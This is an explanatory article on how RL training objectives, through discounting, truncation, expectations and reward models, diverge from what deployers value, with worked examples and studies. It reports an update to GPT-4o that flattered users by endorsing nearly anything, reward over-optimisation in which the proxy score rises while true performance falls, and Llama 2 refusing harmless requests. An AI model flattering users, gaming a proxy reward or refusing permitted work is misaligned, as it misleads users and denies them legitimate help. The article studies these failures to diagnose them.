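# Mismatches between the mathematical objective in training and what deployers value

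## From what a deployer wants to a number a model can be trained on

A machine-learning model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an optimisation algorithm changes them step by step to raise or lower one quantity computed from the model's behaviour, the training objective. Deployers, the people who put the finished system to use, judge it by their own standard, the deployer's criterion, which might be the number of tasks completed over several months or the absence of rare disasters. Deployers seldom write this criterion down as a formula, but the training objective has to be one, and a computer has to be able to estimate it many thousands of times, with little computation each time.

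A training objective and a deployer's criterion are mismatched when they rank two versions of a system in opposite orders. Sometimes the cause is a faulty reward, which gives individual pieces of behaviour the wrong scores. Another cause is the aggregation rule, which combines many scores into one number. Designers discount later reward, cut episodes short, take expectations over outcomes, average different people's preference labels, and sum losses over tokens. Each of these choices can reverse a ranking even when every individual score is right.

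### The general objective

The terms come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At each step the system is in some situation, called the state, and takes an action. The policy is the trained system seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores what the system did. An episode is one stretch of interaction, after which training resets and no later reward counts. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, discounted or not. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the actions are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*), so they choose among far more actions at each step than is typical in games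 or robotics.

Nathan Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective as the expected value of a discounted sum over a finite episode. With the starting prompt written out separately, it reads

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ a prompt drawn from a collection $D$, $\tau$ the record of states and actions in one episode, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

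Somebody chose every symbol on the right-hand side. $D$ determines which situations count, and how often. The expectation over $\tau$ makes a policy's score the mean over everything that might happen, so a disaster in one episode out of ten thousand gets a weight of one ten-thousandth. $T$ is the last step at which reward still counts. If a time or token limit stops the episode there before the task ends, the stop is called a truncation. Reward is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so at $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away is multiplied by $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. In a plain sum, a gain at one step makes up for an equal loss at another. Somebody also chose where $r$ comes from and, if it comes from people, what to do when they disagree.

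A training program computes a loss on a batch of sampled tokens, never $J$ itself. The designer also chooses how much weight each token gets in that loss, and this choice does not appear in the formula.

Chat models usually train on a much simpler version of this objective. Each episode is one prompt and one reply, with a single reward at the end of the reply and $\gamma$ set to 1. The objective is then the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, for prompt $x$ and reply $y$.

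### How developers train language models

Next-token training comes first and uses no reward. The developer takes a large body of text $C$ and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model gives high probability to each token that in fact comes next:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\;\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers then commonly continue training with the same loss on a smaller set of demonstrations, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing text.

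In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a reward model fitted to people's choices supplies the reward. A labeller sees two outputs $o$ and $o'$ for the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a scoring function $R$ on the assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, that

$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(R(x,o)-R(x,o')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under this assumption, a gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scored output, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Only the gaps affect the fit, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would not change it. The reinforcement-learning stage then raises the expected score, usually minus a penalty $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their values at the start of this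 stage.

Early RLHF work made proximal policy optimisation (PPO) the standard algorithm. PPO samples outputs from the current model, scores them, and makes each token more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better the token did than expected. The expected value comes from a second network, which PPO trains to predict, at each token, the return still to come. PPO also limits the size of each change. If an update has already pushed a token's probability far enough in the desired direction, say to 1.2 times its value when the model produced the sample, that token has no further effect on the update.

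Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical problems, doesn't use the second network. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward is used as the expected reward. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25, so before any rescaling the correct answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Dropping the second network saves memory. Lambert notes that it also avoids having to learn value estimates from a language model, for which there is no best practice.

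Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the sampling as well. It starts from the same penalised objective as RLHF and uses the fact that the best policy under that objective has a closed form, so that the reward can be written in terms of the policy itself. The developer can then fit the policy to the pairs directly, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})\big),\qquad h(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

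for a chosen reply $y^{+}$, a rejected reply $y^{-}$ and the starting model $\pi_0$, with $h$ standing in for the reward. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, only an implicit one. Whatever is wrong with the pairs, or with the way the data combine different people's choices, therefore carries over.

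### Why designers use convenient forms

Each of these choices has a reason. Discounting makes it possible to compare policies that run for ever. If one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and another earns 2, both totals are infinite, so the plain sum cannot rank them. With $\gamma=0.99$, the totals are 100 and 200, and the second policy ranks higher. Cutting the episode at a fixed $T$ also makes the sum finite, and it keeps the rest of the hardware from sitting idle while one very long answer finishes.

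Expectations are convenient for a less obvious reason. To improve a policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest. For an expected return that gradient is itself an expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

with $A$ the advantage. The derivation begins with the probability of a whole episode, which is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. The algorithm can therefore run some episodes, average, and have an estimate of the gradient without knowing how the world works. The estimate is noisy, above all when most rewards are 0 and a few are 1. Using the advantage in place of the raw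 return reduces the noise, because subtracting from the return any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient as it was.

That last property distinguishes an exact baseline of this sort, which improves the estimate without changing the objective, from a lower $\gamma$, which may also steady the estimate but changes what the algorithm maximises. The weighting of token losses can do the same as a lower $\gamma$, and Lambert reports that RLHF practitioners often prefer whichever weighting is numerically most stable. That is a sensible way to keep a training run from collapsing, but it doesn't show that the weighting matches anything a deployer wants.

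A labeller who rates nine outputs gives nine data points, while one who ranks them gives $9\times 8/2=36$ comparisons. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that comparisons are also easier for the labeller, because a relative judgement takes less effort than a precise score, varies less, and has the other output as a reference point. However, a comparison records only which output the labeller preferred, not by how much.

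### Three faults that look alike from outside

Suppose a firm trains an agent to repair software over two working sessions. A policy called Quick patches the symptom in the first session, which is worth 6 to the firm, and achieves nothing in the second. A policy called Careful investigates in the first session, which is worth 0, and fixes the cause in the second, which is worth 10. The firm judges a policy by the plain sum of the two sessions, so it wants Careful. Training can produce Quick instead in at least three ways.

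| Fault | Training score of Careful | Training score of Quick | Why training ends at Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aggregation rule: rewards correct, γ = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 6 | Quick has the higher score |
| Reward error: γ = 1, Quick's patch scored at 12 instead of 6 | 10 | 12 | Quick has the higher score |
| Optimiser falls short: rewards correct, γ = 1 | 10 | 6 | Training never found Careful |

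The firm sees the same patched symptom in each case, but each needs a different remedy. Better labels don't fix the discounting, and a more thorough search makes the first two cases worse because it finds the highest-scoring policy more reliably. The firm can tell the cases apart with two checks. The first is to score both policies with the training objective. If Careful scores higher, the optimiser is at fault. If Quick scores higher, the second check is whether the individual rewards match what the firm would have said about each session. If they do, the problem is how the rewards were added up.

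Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. In RLHF, the KL penalty deliberately holds the model near its starting point, so training stops short of the highest reward, and "failed to reach the optimum" has to mean the optimum of the penalised objective. One fault can also hide another. If a weak optimiser never finds a way to exploit a bad discount factor, the problem will go unnoticed until somebody improves the optimiser.

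Reward error is the best documented of the three. It can lead to over-optimisation, which Lambert describes as a run in which the proxy score keeps climbing while performance on the true goal first improves and then gets worse. Unlike an overfitted model, which scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, an over-optimised model also scores better on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of the goal. To avoid the cost of collecting many human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They used it to label the training data for a second, proxy reward model, then tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxy. The relationship between the gold score and the amount of optimisation took a different form for reinforcement learning than for picking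 the best of several samples. In both cases, its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model.

The same fault has reached users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything a user said, and the company rolled it back on 28 April. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of his course that a newly added signal had overpowered the primary rewards, yet the training run looked healthy on the company's metrics, offline benchmarks looked good, and testers comparing the versions preferred the new one. Only expert testers remarked that it "felt off". This belongs with reward error even though OpenAI had mixed several signals, because the mixing happened inside the score of a single reply, before any combining over time, outcomes, people or tokens.

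### Where the phrase "objective mismatch" comes from

The phrase "objective mismatch" is older than RLHF for chat models and comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict how its environment will respond and then uses the predictions to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) observed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the predictor and the controller have separate objectives. The predictor maximises the likelihood of the next state, $\sum_i\log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$, and the controller maximises expected reward. Researchers had assumed that raising one would raise the other.

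They trained 1,000 predictors for cartpole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Better predictors tended to earn more reward when measured on expert data, but the trend disappeared on data covering the whole range of states. They then took a cartpole predictor whose controller earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer alone, about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood slightly improved. This search proves that such predictors exist, but not that ordinary training finds them, so the weak correlations among the 3,400 ordinarily trained models are better evidence for everyday practice.

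Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the 2020 paper with coining the term and found 46 papers that proposed remedies. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, applied the term to RLHF. They argued that training a chat model involves three numerically separate parts: the reward model, the policy, and the evaluations developers use to judge the result. Developers assume that improving one improves the others, but nothing guarantees this. Reward models, for instance, typically agreed with held-out human choices only 60 to 75% of the time. The symptoms they listed included verbosity, hedging and refusals of harmless requests. For example, when asked how to kill a Linux process, Llama 2's chat model responded as if the question were about killing a living thing.

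*The Alignment Ceiling* is mostly about reward error. A reward model that agreed perfectly with users would remove most of the problems it describes, but would not change the effect of a discount factor or a token limit. Lambert and Calandra touch on aggregation when they note that next-token training scores single tokens while nearly all evaluations judge whole outputs, but they treat that as largely separate from the problems of RLHF. They also doubt that DPO solves the mismatch, because it ties the reward model and the policy together but leaves the selection of preference data and the evaluations unchanged. Chaudhari and colleagues use "objective mismatch" for a different gap, between capturing the statistics of language and serving a user's purpose, so readers who meet the term have to check which gap the writer means.

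The 2020 work was closer to a question of aggregation than its successor was. The predictor's loss gave every recorded transition the same weight, whether or not a good controller would come close to it. When Lambert, Amos and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path, control improved for small training sets, although results varied more with large ones. The fix requires an expert path, so, as they say, it is impractical where nobody knows the best path in advance.

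### What it takes to blame the aggregation rule

Almost any disappointing system has some gap between its training objective and what its deployer wanted, so finding a gap explains little. A mismatch counts as the cause of a failure only if it meets three conditions. First, the formula must predict the divergence, in the right direction, from the settings used. Second, the divergence must appear in a trained system. Third, it must shrink when experimenters change only the aggregation rule.

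The last condition matters most, because reward error pushing the same way could also make the prediction come true. It is also the hardest to meet, because changing the rule often changes the optimisation too. In Lambert's example from GRPO, removing one scaling term amounts to raising the learning rate on some prompts, so an experimenter who sees an improvement has to work out which change produced it. The cartpole study comes fairly close to meeting all three conditions. An equally weighted loss has no term for reward, so we would expect that a predictor can have high likelihood without giving good control. Trained predictors showed this mismatch, and reweighting the loss helped, at least with little data.

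How far such a result carries is a separate matter, and for that there are four evidence grades:

- Deployed product: the failure occurred in a system that people were using, as with the GPT-4o update.
- Trained language model in an experiment: researchers produced the effect in a real language model under controlled conditions, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did for reward error.
- Small test environment: the effect appeared in a toy task or simulation such as cartpole.
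- Theorem only: the mathematics shows that the divergence can happen, and nobody has shown it in a trained system. A bound on how much reward an imperfect objective might cost has this grade until somebody measures the loss.

In practice, a high grade tends to make the cause harder to identify. Cartpole takes little computing, and anyone can retrain the predictor with one weight changed. Leading language models in 2026 go through many training stages with different objectives. In one recipe that Lambert describes, developers fine-tune a general model, train specialised copies with extensive reinforcement learning, and then distil the copies into one final model. Kimi K3 used nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. If a model like that gives up on long tasks, any of a dozen objectives could be the cause, and only its developer could afford to repeat the training with one of them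 changed.

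## Discounting later reward

A discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. For an episode with rewards $r_0,\dots,r_{T-1}$, the undiscounted return $G_1$ and the discounted return $G_\gamma$ are

$$G_1=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t,\qquad G_\gamma=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Most deployers care about something closer to the plain sum of rewards. A firm that wants as many tasks as possible finished by the end of the year has no reason to value one finished in March above one finished in October. A discount can describe a real preference in finance, but Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that in other applications γ is an artificial parameter used to reduce noise or make the algorithm converge.

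The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. Nearly two thirds of the total weight falls on the first 1/(1−γ) steps. The last column of the table gives the shortest delay, in steps, at which a reward of 2 counts for less than a reward of 1 received now. This is the smallest whole number $k$ with $2\gamma^k<1$.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Delay at which +2 loses to +1 now |
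|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.00004 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 | 693 steps |

Researchers often train an agent over a much shorter horizon than the one they score it on. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) observes that in many control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, researchers most often train with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but score the agent on the sum of its rewards over 1,000 steps.

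Discounting doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length and the only reward comes at the end, because every policy's score shrinks by the same factor. When success can end an episode early, the discounted return also favours earlier success, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time after 10 steps and another succeeds 90% of the time after 30 steps. At γ = 0.99 they score $0.8\times0.99^{10}\approx0.72$ and $0.9\times0.99^{30}\approx0.67$, so the less reliable policy ranks higher.

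### A small reward soon against a larger one later

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent makes one choice that matters. Action $a_1$ earns +1 at once, and action $a_2$ earns +2 two steps later. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing $a_1$, and set γ = 1/2, so that the later reward is worth $2\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. Then

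$$J_{1/2}=p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{p}{2},\qquad J_1=p+2(1-p)=2-p$$

As $p$ increases, the discounted return rises and the undiscounted return falls. The expected training update is $\tfrac12p(1-p)$, which is positive for $0<p<1$, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. If an agent starts at $p=0.5$, training raises its discounted return from 0.75 towards 1 and lowers its undiscounted return from 1.5 towards 1, the lowest value any policy can get.

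Both rewards are correct and training finds the best policy for its objective, so the problem is neither a reward error nor an optimisation failure. In this case, any γ above about 0.71 would fix it, but a longer delay would bring it back. The evidence grade is theorem only.

### Raising γ

The obvious remedy is to set γ closer to 1, and a theorem David Blackwell proved in 1962 supports it. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, some policy has the highest discounted return for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

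Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the proof. For a fixed policy with expected rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $P$, the vector $v$ of discounted returns from each state satisfies $v=r+\gamma Pv$, so $v=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$. Each entry of $v$ is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' returns from a state is too. Unless that difference is zero everywhere, it can cross zero only finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking stops changing once γ passes some value below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that any policy that is optimal for a γ above a threshold they call the Blackwell discount factor has the highest long-run average reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, a Blackwell-optimal policy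 also maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards.

Below the threshold, a higher γ is not always an improvement. Suppose the left branch of a fork pays 9 now and 20 after two steps, and the right branch pays 28 after one step. The difference in favour of the left is

$$9-28\gamma+20\gamma^2=20(\gamma-0.5)(\gamma-0.9)$$

The left branch has the higher discounted return when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.9, and the right branch has it in between. The left branch also has the higher undiscounted return, 29 against 28, so a designer who raised γ from 0.4 to 0.8 would have switched the optimal policy to the worse branch. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fork, where the preferred branch changes twice as γ rises.

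The threshold can also lie extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites problems with random transitions in which the effective horizon has to be of order $2^{n/3}$, where $n$ is the number of states. At that rate, every 30 extra states multiply the required horizon by about a thousand. These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may need a much shorter horizon. But a designer seldom knows a task's threshold, and the computation needed to solve a discounted problem grows with 1/(1−γ). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that setting γ as close to 1 as the computer allows can also fail, because finite precision can leave the program unable to separate policies that differ only in their short-run rewards.

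Loops cause a further difficulty when the deployer wants the highest total. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that starts in state $s_1$ and pays 1 to reach $s_2$. From there it can pay 1 more and finish, or collect a reward equal to γ and go back to $s_1$. The returns are:

| Policy | Discounted return | Undiscounted return |
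|---|---|---|
| Leave the loop | −1 − γ | −2 |
| Go round for ever | −1 | −∞ |

Each trip round the loop loses 1 − γ, and the losses never stop, yet the discounted return is higher for going round than for leaving at every γ between 0 and 1. This does not contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the loop's reward equals γ, so changing γ also changes the problem. If the reward is fixed at 0.99, leaving the loop becomes the better policy once γ exceeds about 0.997. In practice, the γ needed depends on how little each trip loses, so no value below 1 is safe for all tasks with loops.

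Yin and colleagues also bound how much total return a discounted learner can lose. One term in their bound is proportional to the length of the longest possible episode times 1 − γ, and better training cannot reduce it. With loops, the longest episode is infinite, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, though this doesn't prove that the loss is large. In the three-state example, their remedy is to give the terminal state a value of $2/\gamma$ without changing γ. Leaving then scores $-1-\gamma+\gamma^2\cdot 2/\gamma=-1+\gamma$, which is higher than −1.

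### The missing γ^t

So far we have assumed that training follows the discounted objective. Common algorithms do something slightly different. The gradient formula given earlier for an expected return is exact when γ = 1. For a discounted objective the correct gradient has an extra factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^{t}\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

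Here $Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected discounted return after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, with discounting starting at step $t$. The outer $\gamma^t$ discounts that return for the $t$ steps between the start and step $t$.

Most implementations keep the discount inside $Q_\gamma$ and drop the outer one. Tang and colleagues give the intuitive reason. With the outer factor at γ = 0.99, step 500 would have a weight of 0.0066 in the update, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step episode.

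Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, in the popular code library Stable Baselines. All eight omit the explicit $\gamma^t$ weighting. Only one of the eight original papers pointed this out, and two misstated which gradient they used. The paper that introduced A3C, a well-known algorithm for Atari games, incorrectly described its update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return.

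If the update doesn't follow the discounted objective, it might still follow some other one. Nota and Thomas prove that in general it follows none. Take an agent with two consecutive choices. In the first state it moves on with probability $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and otherwise the episode ends. In the second it earns +1 with probability $\sigma(\theta_2)$ and otherwise 0, where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Without the outer discount, the two components of the update are

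$$F_1=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\qquad F_2=\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

The first has a factor of γ because the reward comes one step after the first choice. The second is missing the γ that the correct formula would give it.

Suppose $F$ were the gradient of some function $J$. Then $F_1$ would be the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta_1$, and $F_2$ the derivative with respect to $\theta_2$. For a smooth function, the order in which we take two derivatives makes no difference, so $\partial F_2/\partial\theta_1$ would have to equal $\partial F_1/\partial\theta_2$. But the two derivatives are

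$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial\theta_2}=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2),\qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial\theta_1}=\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

Since σ′ is never zero, they differ by a factor of γ for all parameter values and agree only at γ = 1. With a discount, no such $J$ exists, even locally.

In this example, $F$ not being a gradient does no harm by itself. Both components of $F$ are positive, so training still raises both probabilities and approaches the best policy. Other useful methods also follow updates that are not gradients. For example, temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate values, converges to a sensible answer under suitable conditions.

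The second example from Nota and Thomas is one where the update does lead to a bad policy. The agent makes two choices that affect reward, and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing $a_1$ in both. With γ = 0, the rewards are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Afterwards | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | +1 | −2 | +100 | +99 |
| Always $a_2$ | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

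At γ = 0 only the first reward counts towards the discounted return, which is +1 for $a_1$ and −1 for $a_2$. So $a_1$ is better by either standard. The correct discounted gradient uses the first state alone, where it equals $+2p(1-p)$, and it would lead to $a_1$. The undiscounted gradient, $198p(1-p)$, would do so as well. The usual update adds the contributions of both states at full weight but looks only at the immediate reward in each:

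$$2p(1-p)-4p(1-p)=-2p(1-p)$$

This is negative at every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so training drives the agent towards always choosing $a_2$. Its discounted return tends to −1 and its undiscounted return to −99, although +1 and +99 were available. The immediate reward of 2 at the second choice dominates because the update gives that state full weight but leaves out what follows from it.

A discount of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 and above if the episodes are long enough. The shared parameter resembles practice, since a neural network also uses the same parameters in many states. Their October 2026 version limits the result to the plain update summed over an episode, with exact values and data from the current policy. PPO reuses each batch of data for several clipped updates, so the theorem doesn't establish what PPO as a whole maximises.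 The grade for both results is theorem only.

The error from the missing factor shrinks as γ rises. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, writes the undiscounted objective as

$$J=\sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,V_\gamma(s),\qquad d_\gamma(s)=\Pr(S_0=s)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\Pr(S_t=s)$$

where $V_\gamma(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$. By the product rule, the gradient of $J$ has two parts, one for how the parameters change the values $V_\gamma$ and one for how they change $d_\gamma$, which depends on the states the policy visits. The usual update is exactly the first part, and the missing second part has a factor of 1 − γ. In the example just given, the missing part is $200p(1-p)$, the effect of the second choice on whether the agent reaches the state worth +100 or the one worth −100. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the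 Distribution Mismatch* (2025) reaches a similar result by comparing the update with the exact discounted gradient. After normalisation the gap is again of order 1 − γ, including in tasks that never end.

Nota uses the decomposition to prove convergence when γ rises during training. Let update $i$ have step size $\alpha_i$ and discount factor $\gamma_i$. The conditions are

$$\sum_i\alpha_i=\infty,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i^2<\infty,\qquad \alpha_i\ge c\,(1-\gamma_i)$$

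for some positive constant $c$. A schedule with $\alpha_i=1/i$ and $\gamma_i=1-1/i$ satisfies them, reaching γ = 0.99 at the hundredth update and 0.999 at the thousandth. The undiscounted return then converges and its gradient goes to zero, so training approaches points where no small change improves the return to first order. These may be poor local solutions. The theorem also assumes exact updates and a smoothness condition on the policy that, as Nota concedes, standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

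In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested what seems the simplest repair, which is to restore the outer factor $\gamma^t$. They trained PPO with and without it on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, at several discount factors, for 12 combinations. The version without the factor did better in 8 of the 12, even though they scored the discounted return. They then changed the tasks so that every reward switched sign late in the episode, after $\gamma^t$ had fallen below 0.05. On these tasks, PPO with the factor did better by a large margin in 10 of the 12.

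Results from a third version of PPO suggest why. This version trained the output that controlled the robot on the correctly weighted steps, and used the late steps only to train a second output that shared the network's lower layers. It recovered some of the loss in all 8 cases where restoring the factor had hurt performance, and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them. So late steps apparently help the network learn useful internal features, but do harm when they require different behaviour from the early steps. This evidence raises the missing factor's grade to "small test environment", although the harm appeared only in tasks the experimenters designed to produce it.

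### Why a discount often scores better anyway

If the deployer wants the plain sum of rewards, γ should in theory be 1 throughout. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PPO on six MuJoCo tasks. They varied only the discount used by the critic, PPO's value network, setting it to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. They tuned the learning rates separately for each setting, averaged 30 runs, and measured the undiscounted return in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The best discount was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered the return.

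One explanation is that discounting reduces variance. An undiscounted critic learns from sums of up to 1,000 noisy rewards, and a discount shrinks the contribution of the distant ones. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on a single reward plus its own prediction for the next state, which is a much less noisy target. At γ = 1 this beat ordinary PPO in four tasks, so noise was part of the problem, but a discount factor below 1 still worked better.

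They then gave the critic extra sampled transitions from each state, which should have reduced the noise further if the critic's predictions were accurate. The extra data did almost no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks. The undiscounted critic seemed to predict badly in states it had not trained on.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a second explanation, that long horizons make it harder for a network to learn good internal features, or representations. To separate this effect from variance, they replaced the discount with a hard limit of $H$ steps and gave every reward within it full weight. When the network learned only the predictions for horizons up to $H$, an $H$ shorter than the episode usually did best. When it always learned predictions for all 1,024 horizons but used only the one for $H$, the longest $H$ was almost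 always among the best. The noise in the targets was comparable in the two designs, which suggests that the difference came from what the shared layers had learned. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that features always get harder to learn as γ rises.

These results are strong evidence about learning but weaker evidence about rankings. A robot that runs well for the next 100 steps will usually also run well over 1,000, so a short horizon probably does little harm on such tasks. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) presents tasks where it can do a lot of harm. A simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit or recolour zones on a map. In one version, TimedTSP, each of 15 zones has its own deadline, and missing one ends the episode.

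Ordinary PPO again did better with a discount. On all three of their tasks, training at γ = 0.99 gave a higher undiscounted return than training at γ = 1. Li and colleagues then changed how PPO estimates values. The critic now predicted the spread of the return as well as its mean, and it made more cautious updates in states where the return was very uncertain. With that change, training at γ = 1 matched or beat ordinary discounted PPO on every task. They also trained a two-level method, in which one policy picks the next zone without discounting and another steers towards it. The average returns on TimedTSP were:

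| Method | Discounted return (γ = 0.99) | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, trained at γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| PPO with the new value estimate, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Two-level method, γ = 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

Ordinary PPO ranks first on discounted return and last on undiscounted return. The policies' behaviour was consistent with their training objectives on one map where two zones were about to expire. The policy trained with discounting always went to the nearest zone first, and most of its attempts soon failed. The policy trained without discounting, using the new value estimate, went straight to the two urgent zones in every attempt.

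The comparison comes close to meeting all three conditions for blaming an aggregation rule. Discounting should produce short-sighted choices, and the trained policies made them. At γ = 0.99 the new value estimate did no better than ordinary PPO, so the gain on TimedTSP came from removing the discount, which helped once the critic could work without it. The evidence grade is "small test environment". But on the recolouring task the two-level method won on both measures, so discounting can't have been ordinary PPO's only weakness there.

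A discounted objective can thus be the wrong one and still produce the better policy, if the algorithm cannot optimise the right one. Whether discounting helps overall depends on the task and on the quality of the value estimate. On NetHack, a dungeon game with long episodes, *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) reports that PPO's return kept rising as γ increased to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed at higher values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a network to adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm as it runs, and found that larger discount factors covered more of the task but made learning less stable.

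Tang and colleagues, who also found that γ of 0.999 or more rarely works well when training with the full outer discount, mention another possible cause besides variance. At a long horizon the values are large sums, and the differences between actions may be small by comparison, so an approximate value estimate can easily blur them. Their alternative is to build the value for a high discount factor γ′ out of estimates at a lower γ. The simplest correction is

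$$V_{\gamma'}(s_0)\approx V_\gamma(s_0)+(\gamma'-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}V_\gamma(s_t)\right]$$

and each further term shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $(\gamma'-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Going from 0.99 to 0.999, that factor is 0.9, so many terms would be necessary for an accurate value, and every term adds noise. Algorithms based on the idea nevertheless improved performance in their experiments.

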